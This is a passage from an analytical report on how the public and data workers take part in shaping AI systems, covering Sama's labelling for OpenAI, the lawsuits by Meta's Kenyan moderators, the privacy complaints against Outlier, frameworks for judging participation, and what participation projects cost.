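At least some of the changes reached the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a new version on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after the study came out, with "several other improvements based on public input". They name two sections, "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together", but don't identify the sentences that participants influenced. The notes on later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, cover subjects such as mental health and teenage users and don't credit any further public exercise.

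Public opinion may still have influenced the later versions. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

OpenAI says that the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a new rule may take a while to affect conversations. Models don't always follow established rules either. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent in *SpecEval*, but scored lower on some important rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation.

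## Pay and working conditions of data workers

The people OpenAI consulted could propose changes to its rules, but most people who label data or rate answers for a living follow rules that others wrote. They rarely work directly for the developer, which usually hires a contractor that either hires the workers or passes the job to another contractor. This arrangement affects how much workers earn, whether anybody answers their questions, and who is responsible if the work makes them ill.

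### From the developer to the worker

Developers buy data work in two main ways. One is through an outsourcing company such as Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Its data workers are employees who work shifts under a manager. The other is through a platform such as Scale AI's Outlier, whose workers are freelancers who log in, take whatever tasks the website offers and lose income when it offers none.

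The developer usually decides how to label the material and agrees a price with the contractor. The contractor sets wages and daily targets and arranges any counselling. A worker who finds a gap in the guidelines may have to wait for an answer from another company, often on another continent.

Dividing the decisions also lets each company treat a problem as the other's responsibility. Even if the contract between the companies requires fair pay, as Anthropic's contracts do, workers usually can't enforce that requirement.

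### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-documented example comes from Nairobi. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in detail. About three dozen workers labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a toxic-text detector that became part of ChatGPT. These workers had a different job from InstructGPT's labellers, who ranked a model's answers.

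*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a report for TIME, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and anonymous interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that, or 11 to 16 per cent.

The difference was not all profit, because the workers' figures are after tax and, according to Sama, the $12.50 also paid for infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Sama disputed several of the other figures, as the table shows.

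| Subject | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

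All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and called the experience "torture". The counselling failed some of the people it was meant for, but interviews with four people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't establish how common such harm was among the three dozen workers.

The project ended after a dispute over instructions. In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI under a separate pilot, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early and dismissed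 the staff who had accepted the request without proper checks.

Sama's managers gave employees a second reason, a TIME investigation of the company's work for Facebook published that same month. Some workers lost their jobs, and most moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, which had made up almost 30 per cent of a junior worker's combined basic pay and bonus. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

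Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI* reported that some of the workers asked Kenya's Parliament in 2023 to investigate OpenAI and Sama. They said the work had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the work had been challenging, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*.

### The lawsuits against Meta

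The main court cases concern a different kind of work, content moderation, which Sama also did in Nairobi for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes two claims by former moderators. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In March 2023, after Meta had closed the Nairobi centre, 183 moderators sued, alleging that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

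Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it had no registered business there and did not employ the moderators. A judge found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did their work in Facebook's own software. This reasoning could also apply to AI raters, many of whom use a developer's own interface and follow its guidelines. If higher courts accept it, hiring a contractor would no longer be enough to avoid an employer's duties in Kenya.

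The moderators have won several rulings on where they can sue, but have waited years for a decision on their claims. Mediation failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the cases. Rulings due on 12 February 2026 did not come, according to *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (Capital FM, 2026). The dispute was still going on in November, when Ngugi wrote *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is an average of 120 million shillings each, or nearly 500 years of a junior OpenAI labeller's basic pay.

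Kenyan politicians have meanwhile considered the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which campaigners say would shield client technology companies from such lawsuits. Nderi (2025), in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, reports that a group of workers asked the High Court to strike the bill down, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally. The government faces a dilemma, because clients that face lawsuits in Kenya can take their work elsewhere.

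Workers have little protection when a client ends a contract. In April 2026 Meta ended another contract with Sama, which then announced 1,108 redundancies. Sama had tried to persuade Meta to stay, according to Kimani's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026). The workers got six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). They had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI, and in February some had told Swedish newspapers that the footage showed people having sex or using the toilet. The timing makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion but doesn't prove it.

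Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop content moderation and language work and concentrate on labelling images and video. Its workers still encountered disturbing or private material in the smart-glasses footage.

### Low by whose standard?

A wage of $1.32 an hour is more fairly compared with pay for other jobs in Nairobi than with pay in San Francisco. Perrigo gives the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi as $1.52 an hour. The most junior labellers took home slightly less than this and the quality checkers somewhat more, though the comparison is rough because minimum wages are normally set before tax. The work was therefore not unusually badly paid for the city, and the workers' protests when it ended suggest that their alternatives were worse.

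Unlike receptionists, Sama's data workers spent nine hours a day reading about child abuse, for a bonus of about $3 a shift. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty, which makes it harder to defend paying so little extra for such unpleasant work.

OpenAI could also have paid more without much effect on its budget. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50. Raising pay by $2 an hour would have cost about $32,000 before tax and at least doubled nearly all the workers' take-home pay. OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion by the time Perrigo's article appeared. The Indian non-profit Karya pays at least $5 an hour, so a much higher wage is evidently possible in a poorer country. Firms that recruit doctors and lawyers to judge model answers must also pay far more than Sama did, because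 these professionals have other ways to earn a living.

### What workers in other countries report

Data workers in richer countries also face low pay and insecurity. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The results appear in Communications Workers of America's 2025 report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

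The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and healthcare, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. Respondents often complained about waiting. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn about $11.80 an hour.

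The respondents chose to answer a survey run by a union and a campaign group, which may have attracted workers with grievances, so its percentages can't safely be applied to all American data workers. The survey's comparison with poorer countries goes too far if it is about pay, because $15 is more than seven times what Sama's best-paid checkers took home. The comparison is more convincing on unpaid time, poor training and lack of control.

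Workers in the same survey also valued flexible and accessible work. For a parent or a disabled person who can't commute, this may be the best job available. But flexibility is worth less if the worker has to wait at the computer for tasks. Paying for waiting time would remove much of this problem without imposing fixed hours.

Other evidence comes from workers' own accounts. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project started by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), publishes their essays, comics and podcasts. In a recent one, Susana Opazo from Chile describes filming her own housework to train robots. The contributors are self-selected, but their accounts can reveal kinds of work that survey writers would not have thought to ask about.

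*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports one of the most detailed accounts, from Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan. He said he had spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as AI companions in sexual chats with people who were probably in the United States. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and his marriage suffered. Koebler writes that many Kenyan labellers earn only a few dollars a day. That is consistent with the pay at Sama only for people who get a few hours of work a day, and the article is based on interviews, not a sample.

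Fairwork, a project based at the Oxford Internet Institute, scores platforms out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform earns a point only if there is enough evidence that it meets the standard. The scores make platforms easier to compare, but a low score can mean either that conditions are bad or that the company has not shown they are good.

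### The complaints against Scale AI

Platforms use software to monitor freelancers who work from home. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the AI training platform Outlier under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb says in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, but the complaints don't show how many of them it tracked.

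The complaints make three main allegations:

- Trackers from other companies collected data about people while they worked. The French complaint says that one of them logged cursor movements and typing.
- Workers had to prove their identity repeatedly, with images of official documents and video of their faces.
- Four workers asked for the data that Scale AI held about them and got no answer.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices, obtains consent, and needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

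Outlier's own documents confirm that it monitors some workers closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice from August about a separate screen-monitoring tool. On some projects, the tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. According to the notice, Scale AI relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis for this monitoring. That basis requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights.

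Scale AI has a legitimate interest in catching fraud, and Xu and Malkin also had to record typing and pasting to spot suspected AI answers. Outlier's privacy policy also allows sending data to advertising networks, which is harder to defend than screen captures on a confidential project because it doesn't help show whether a rater is honest.

### How working conditions affect the data

Bad conditions can also harm the developer that buys the labels. If Sama's workers had to label 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, they had about two minutes for each, even if they took no breaks. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and would take roughly four minutes just to read. At Sama's figure of 70 passages, workers would have had more than seven minutes for each. Whether they could have read the longest passages properly therefore depends partly on which figure is right.

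Workers in the American survey reported the same problem. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks without enough training. These are the workers' opinions, since the survey did not check their labels. A developer could measure the effect of time limits quite cheaply by giving the same items to workers with and without a limit and comparing the labels.

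Higher pay alone might not make labels much more accurate, though the case for a decent wage doesn't depend on accuracy. For *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid workers on Mechanical Turk different amounts for the same simple tasks. Workers who were paid more per task did more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded. Short online tasks are a poor guide to months of reading about abuse, but the result suggests that a developer who wants better labels should allow more time as well as pay more.

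In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada found that the instructions given to data workers reflected the clients' view of the world, and that workers who depended on the income tended to obey them even when they might have seen things differently. They studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, examining 210 instruction documents and interviewing 55 workers, managers and clients. Miceli now leads research at DAIR, which campaigns for data workers, but the study did not rely only on workers' accounts.

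A Sama worker had to label a story in which a character seems to consent partway through a rape. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence, but the document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. Sama paid commission for accuracy and speed, so a worker in her position had an incentive to guess what the client wanted and move on. If many workers guessed alike, their labels would be consistent, and the developer could easily mistake this for real agreement.

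Guidelines are sometimes necessary. For example, workers who label data for a detector of illegal content need to use the same definition. Guidelines do more harm when a developer wants to know what people think of a chatbot's answers. A rater who has to prefer the more cautious answer can't tell the developer that the answer is condescending. Recruiting raters from more countries won't add many new opinions if they all have to apply the same rules and risk losing work when they don't.

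### Which laws reach these workers

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). Convention No. 193 covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). It applies to the self-employed as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, 2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the convention addresses.

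The convention should therefore cover people who rate answers on a platform like Outlier, but only in countries that ratify it and put it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*). ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one is unlikely to bind any country before mid-2027.

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform controls how someone works, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so a rater in Vienna could use it against an American company. It does not cover raters doing the same tasks in Nairobi.

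The directive also bars platforms from identifying a worker by comparing their face with a database of many people. Platforms may still check a worker's face against data the worker has already provided, if other law permits this. Outlier's identity checks may be allowed under the directive for this reason, so the GDPR complaints still matter.

Neither instrument would probably have helped the people who labelled text for OpenAI, because they were already employees and their employer, an outsourcing company, is not a platform in the usual sense. They lacked a claim against the client whose material had harmed them. The Kenyan judge's "true employer" finding addresses that gap, which may be why the bill to protect clients has met strong opposition.

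### Workers' organisations

Data workers have begun to organise, but this is difficult because non-disclosure agreements often forbid them to talk about their work, and freelancers may never meet a colleague. The Data Labelers Association in Kenya, where Asia is secretary general, wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to the harshest non-disclosure agreements. Its president, Joan Kinyua, also campaigned against the Business Laws Bill, as Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* shows.

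Employees have stronger legal tools than freelancers. In Germany, workers at TikTok and at the outsourcing companies Majorel and Telus have set up works councils, elected bodies that an employer must consult on many decisions. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling could help Sama's staff bargain with Sama, but a contractor can't easily raise wages if its client can move the contract somewhere cheaper.

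A new network, Data Workers United, aims to connect workers across borders. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people joined its first online meeting in late November. Workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States started the network with DAIR and the Berlin group Superrr. Over the next two years it plans to offer training and support for labour disputes, and it is considering a world congress in autumn 2027. A philanthropic organisation linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, funds the network, so workers on very low wages can take part without paying dues. However, the network will need another source of income if the donor stops funding it.

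## How much power participants receive

Data workers who organise can threaten to strike. People who join a workshop or answer a survey about an AI system have much less bargaining power, because the organiser can usually replace them or carry on without them. They have only as much influence as the organiser gives them, and some organisers want people's data or approval more than their decisions.

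### Participation-washing

Aid agencies and city planners have long invited people to take part in projects without letting them change much. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned that AI researchers could do the same, and called the practice participation-washing.

Some participants barely notice that they are working. Drivers who use Google Maps supply the movement data behind its traffic predictions, and people who pick out photographs to prove they are human are also labelling images. This work improves products and benefits their owners, but the workers often haven't consented and are almost never paid. Drivers get free traffic predictions in return, which many would consider a fair trade, but they have no say in what Google does with the data.

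Consultation can also fail by becoming a formality. Some cities require planners to hold public workshops before they can get a permit, and Sloane and colleagues note that experts may then ignore what people tell them. Planners can still cite the workshop to defend themselves when somebody objects.

Even sincere consultation loses its value when a product spreads to new places. A company might design a tool with patients in one city and then sell it in fifty others without consulting patients there. Software is profitable largely because each new customer costs little to serve, and consulting people in every new place would reduce that profit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can make a truly just AI product. Their recommendations are more modest: ask for consent, pay people for their work, design each consultation for its setting, and call a project just only if the partnership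 is genuine and long-term.

### Birhane's tests

Sloane and colleagues offered examples but no way to assess a particular project. Birhane and colleagues suggest judging participation by four attributes:

- **Reciprocity:** whether participants get a fair return for what they contribute.
- **Reflexivity:** whether the people involved can examine the project critically, including its aims.
- **Empowerment:** how far participants can shape the project and their own part in it.
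- **Duration:** whether they take part once or over a long period.

An appendix turns these into 17 questions for organisers, some of them demanding. Can participants question whether the product should exist? What will they own? Can they withdraw without harm to themselves or their community? Would the organisers redo the data collection if participants objected to how it was done?

Birhane and colleagues discuss the Data Cards Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. It encourages participants to think critically about a dataset but gives them fixed roles and tasks. They can improve the documentation of a dataset of faces, for example, but can't stop anyone from using the dataset to track refugees.

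Organisers answer the questions about their own projects, there is no passing score, and nothing obliges a company to act on its answers. Six of the seven researchers who wrote the questions worked at Google or DeepMind, so they presumably knew how companies operate. The length of people's involvement is also a poor guide by itself to how much power they have. Sama's labellers, for example, worked on OpenAI's passages for months without deciding anything.

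### What organisers do in practice

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects, of which only eight involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. Just three involved community members from beginning to end.

Companies publish much less about their projects. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people for *Going public* (2023), including nine practitioners at commercial AI companies. Most could name participatory methods, but few could describe using one. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders, generally experts, about a product. It was often unclear who in a company was responsible for participation. One interviewee suggested that publishing details of the methods could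 give away intellectual property. One interviewee with enough funding was under pressure to produce the desired result and had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

These interviews took place before Anthropic and OpenAI ran the public exercises described earlier, so large companies now do somewhat more. But the organisers made the final decisions in both exercises.

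Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International, excluding companies' own guidance. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted developers to involve people so that power over AI would be shared more widely. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on. Only 11 per cent said they had involved people to give those affected some agency. The most common reason, chosen by 58 per cent, was to understand people's needs.

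| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected the group | Practitioners who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues found that practitioners who thought their system affected a group were not significantly more likely to involve it, and concluded that being affected makes no difference to whether people are heard. Their survey of 130 practitioners is too small to show this, because 4 per cent of the sample is only about five people. The low rates of involvement are better evidence that affected people are rarely heard.

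In ten follow-up interviews, nobody described working out a system's purpose with its users or the people it affected. Most outsiders came in late to test a prototype, when they could get a confusing button changed but the company had already decided what to build. One interviewee had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about bad publicity.

Most of the survey's respondents came from Prolific, which has no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on people's own descriptions of their jobs. But all three studies drew on people or papers with an interest in participation, so the rest of the industry probably does even less of it.

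### Why general-purpose models make it harder

The developer of a foundation model, a large model that others adapt for many tasks, can't list the people the model will affect, whereas a hospital building a tool for booking appointments knows who its patients are. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that not knowing who will be affected creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any community can shape a model intended for almost every use.

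Researchers have rated existing methods on the scale from Delgado and colleagues, which runs from consulting people to letting them own the project. RLHF got the lowest rating on every dimension, because raters can give only one kind of input, usually a ranking of answers, and the developer decides how that input is used. Public rule-writing and red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave, scored slightly higher on who takes part. In both cases the developer still decides what to do with the results.

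It is also hard to ask people useful questions about a model when its uses are unknown. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher could say far more about a tutoring program for a particular class, such as which pupils would copy its answers without reading them.

By the time a school considers an AI tutoring program, the model's developer has already made the most important decisions, including what data to train on and how the model basically behaves. The company that made the tutoring program can fine-tune the model, but many of its faults remain. A school that wants the model itself changed has to compete for the developer's attention with every other group that uses it.

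Companies also have little reason to share control, since they answer to shareholders and are rarely liable for what customers do with a model. Suresh and colleagues think participants' power would be limited even if a university, a government or an open-source project built the model, because someone at the centre would still have to decide what suits everyone.

However, developers could give participants more power than even the most participatory projects do now. A developer could promise to follow a public panel's decision on one clear question, such as whether a model may imitate real people's voices. This would give the public as a whole real power, but it would do little for the harder problem of giving power to a small community whose needs differ from the majority's.

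### Moving decisions closer to the use

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers above the general model, or "foundation", where people can make decisions. The "subfloor" would serve a whole sector, such as healthcare, and would be run by charities, unions or local governments. The "surface" would be one application in one place.

In their medical example, a company offers software that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. It would work like this:

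1. Patient organisations collect speech in the dialects and accents of their communities, and identify dangers to check for. An organisation in a mainly Black area might ask midwives what the software could get wrong about pregnancy.
2. The organisations pool the recordings, use them to fine-tune a shared speech model, and test it regularly for those dangers.
3. Staff and patients at one hospital decide whether they want the software at all. If they do, they test it on their own patients and agree how a patient can opt out.

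Clinics that pool their data can collect enough speech in every dialect, which a single clinic could not do. A sector can also put pressure on the developer. For example, a journalists' union that licenses its members' articles together and demands that developers remove unlicensed ones from their training data has much more leverage than one reporter with a lawsuit.

All of these examples are hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues admit that responsibility could become unclear when the notes are wrong, because the developer, the sector body and the hospital can each blame another. A sector body with a very broad remit could also become as remote as the developer. And a hospital would struggle to use its right to refuse the software if it came built into the patient record system.

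Peter and Devlin (2025) suggest in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that some communities should train models to represent them. They imagine a video game in which one language model generates the dialogue for all the minor characters. A community that is usually stereotyped in games trains its own small add-on to the model, licenses it to the studio, and withdraws the licence if the story turns out to be insulting.

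The add-on would use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model alone and learns only a compact correction. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. For one such grid, W, the adapted version is:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B can have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A can have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the community trains only about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. This makes training much cheaper, though it still takes skill and suitable data. An add-on works only with the model it was made for, so the community may have to train another when the studio switches models.

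Peter and Devlin want more central control in their other example, a chatbot that informs voters before an election, because voters need a common source of facts, whereas members of a community who dislike its game character can make another. If every party ran its own chatbot, each party could tell its supporters only what they already believed. Peter and Devlin would rather have a public body or trusted third party run one chatbot that presents the range of reasonable views on each issue, with parties, citizens and independent monitors involved in its design.

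### The case for giving participants less

Many organisers believe that a little participation is better than none. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours, "but I would argue it's better than nothing". Often it is, since a wheelchair user can easily discover in two hours that a route planner ignores stairs. Delgado and colleagues reply that participation can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful. Much depends on what the organiser does afterwards. The route test becomes harmful if the company cites it as proof that disabled people approve of the whole product.

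**Participants may not want to decide.** The same researcher said full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision, and then "they don't have a life to live". Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, but the worry is reasonable. Suresh and colleagues also recognise that people with little power may not want to spend their free time governing datasets. But exercising power doesn't always take much time. A community can hold a veto and rarely use it, or appoint somebody it trusts, as Te Hiku's contributors did when they relied on a guardian.

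**Safety may have to come before popular preferences.** Peter and Devlin accept that communities advocating violence against others should not get a platform, and expect that game studios may have to moderate what their characters say. OpenAI made a similar argument when it refused to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences. Some limits are necessary, but a developer that announces them only after hearing from the public can call any unwelcome answer unsafe. Publishing the limits and the reasons for them beforehand would be fairer, because people would know what they can decide.

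Birhane and colleagues argue that elected governments may have a better claim than company panels to make some decisions about AI. Citizens have a right to hold their government to account, while a company's panel answers to nobody outside the company. A legislature should therefore decide whether the police may use face recognition, however well a company runs its consultation. The argument is weaker for a chatbot used in a hundred countries, since no government represents all its users, and for minorities whose own governments have treated them badly.

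Governments can also require companies to involve people. Kallina and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed on its purpose with the communities it will affect. Companies could satisfy such a law with token workshops, like those Sloane and colleagues describe in city planning, unless someone checks whether the communities changed anything.

### One checklist for three projects

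The same five questions apply to Masakhane's translation project, Te Hiku's Māori speech recogniser and the public constitution that Anthropic made with the Collective Intelligence Project.

| Question | Masakhane | Te Hiku | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | The network's members | The broadcaster, which wanted to transcribe its archive | Anthropic and its partner |
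| Who could refuse? | Members, who could object to plans | Speakers, who could decline to record, and Te Hiku, which turned companies away | Participants, but only by not taking part |
| Who chose the final rule? | Members, who selected the data and judged the translations | Te Hiku, which wrote the licence and decided when a model was good enough | The researchers, who set the cut-off and reworded the statements |
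| Who can reverse it? | Members, for their own later models | Te Hiku, which can change the licence | Anthropic |
| Who gained? | Members, through skills and tools, and possibly companies that use the results | Māori speakers and Te Hiku | Anthropic, through research and a new principle, and perhaps disabled users |

Masakhane gave its members the most influence over the work. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies could still profit most from the results, and members have little means of stopping them. Contributors to the broadcaster Te Hiku, by contrast, did not choose the project or write the licence, but Te Hiku can refuse a company on their behalf. A speaker who disagrees with its decision has much less power over Te Hiku than Te Hiku has over the company.

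The public constitution gave its participants the least control, although it may have affected the most people. Peter and Devlin criticise Anthropic for adopting only one of the public's principles in its later models. That fairly reflects how much the exercise changed, but it overstates how far Anthropic and the public disagreed. About half of the public's ideas were already in the company's own constitution, and participants had no way to make Anthropic adopt the rest.

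## What participation costs, and the cheaper substitutes

Projects that give people real influence need staff the community trusts and time for meetings and explanations. Organisers seldom publish what this costs. Many report only what they paid participants, which can be a small part of the total.

### What the published figures cover

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's 1,500 participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which comes to £15,750 before the recruitment platform's fee. For the follow-up, *PRISM-X*, the researchers paid 530 of the same people £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500.

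Deliberation can be just as cheap if it happens online and in writing. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes writing rules for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Americans read about each subject, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 turned the most widely supported answers into draft rules. Experts then corrected the draft, a new group of participants commented on it, and a larger group voted on the result. Each subject took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Overall support for the three sets of rules was 75 to 81 per cent, and at least 70 per cent in every demographic group measured.

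Two African speech projects have published what they paid speakers. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting about 3,000 hours in five Kenyan languages and paying speakers $16 for each hour that passed checks. In Nigeria, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) paid more than 250 people $15 each to read about 250 sentences.

| Project | What the sum covers | Participants | Per participant | Per item |
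|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Participants' pay, £15,750 | 1,500 | £10.50 | 23p per score |
| PRISM-X | Participants' pay, about £5,500 | 530 | £10.40 | 8p per judgement |
| Collective dialogues | One subject, about $10,000 | Over 1,500 | Under $7 | 10 cents per vote |
| AfriVoices-KE | Speakers' pay, about $48,000 | 4,777 | $10 | $16 per checked hour |
| NaijaS2ST | Speakers' pay, at least $3,750 | Over 250 | $15 | 6 cents per sentence |

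PRISM-X's judgements look cheap mainly because each person gave 128 of them, compared with 46 scores in PRISM. Participants talked to four models at once and then answered overlapping questions, such as how much they liked each conversation and how engaging it was. Extra answers from the same person can't replace the opinions of people who weren't asked. Technical errors affected 6.7 per cent of the conversations, and leaving those out raises the price to nearly 9p per usable judgement.

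The dialogues were cheap partly because each participant voted on only a small share of the answers, and software estimated their votes on the rest. If 273 people each answer one question, they can cast more than 74,000 votes on one another's answers. A whole run covered several questions and collected fewer than 100,000 real votes. Konya also works for Remesh, the company whose platform hosted the dialogues, so another organiser might have to pay more.

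Konya and colleagues put the cost of a citizens' assembly at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. A $500,000 assembly with 100 members, for example, would cost $5,000 a person. Members can question experts and argue with each other for days, which is hard to do by voting on written answers.

### What the sums leave out

PRISM's researchers also had to build an interface, run 33 separate country studies and sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity and religion by hand. They have not published what this work or their own time cost. PRISM-X had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and free computing from a centre in Texas, but its researchers have not published a total cost either. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published no budgets for gathering public input on chatbot rules.

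The speech projects show how large the other costs can be. Wanzare and colleagues paid $38 to transcribe an hour of speech and $27 to review it. An hour that needed both cost $81, of which the speaker received only a fifth. In Nigeria, *NaijaS2ST* spent over $11,000 on translation, at 50 cents a sentence. This was nearly three times what 250 speakers would have earned.

The Kenyan team also built its own app, because existing ones were too hard to adapt, and prepared 10,196 questions and pictures to get people talking. The local mobilisers who found the speakers received allowances. A grant for a larger project gives a rough idea of the full cost. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, or about $244 per recorded hour. NTU (2025) reports that Meta also funded the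 project, so the actual cost per hour was higher.

Developing a method can cost more than using it. OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The team that ran the collective dialogues would have spent about $30,000 of its grant on its three runs.

World Wide Dishes has not published a budget or a record of hours worked. Hall and colleagues list ten organisers who were each involved for 7 to 12 months, 91 months in total, while holding other jobs or studying. If each organiser worked only one eight-hour day a month, their combined time would average nearly an hour for each of the 765 dishes.

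### What participants and go-betweens pay

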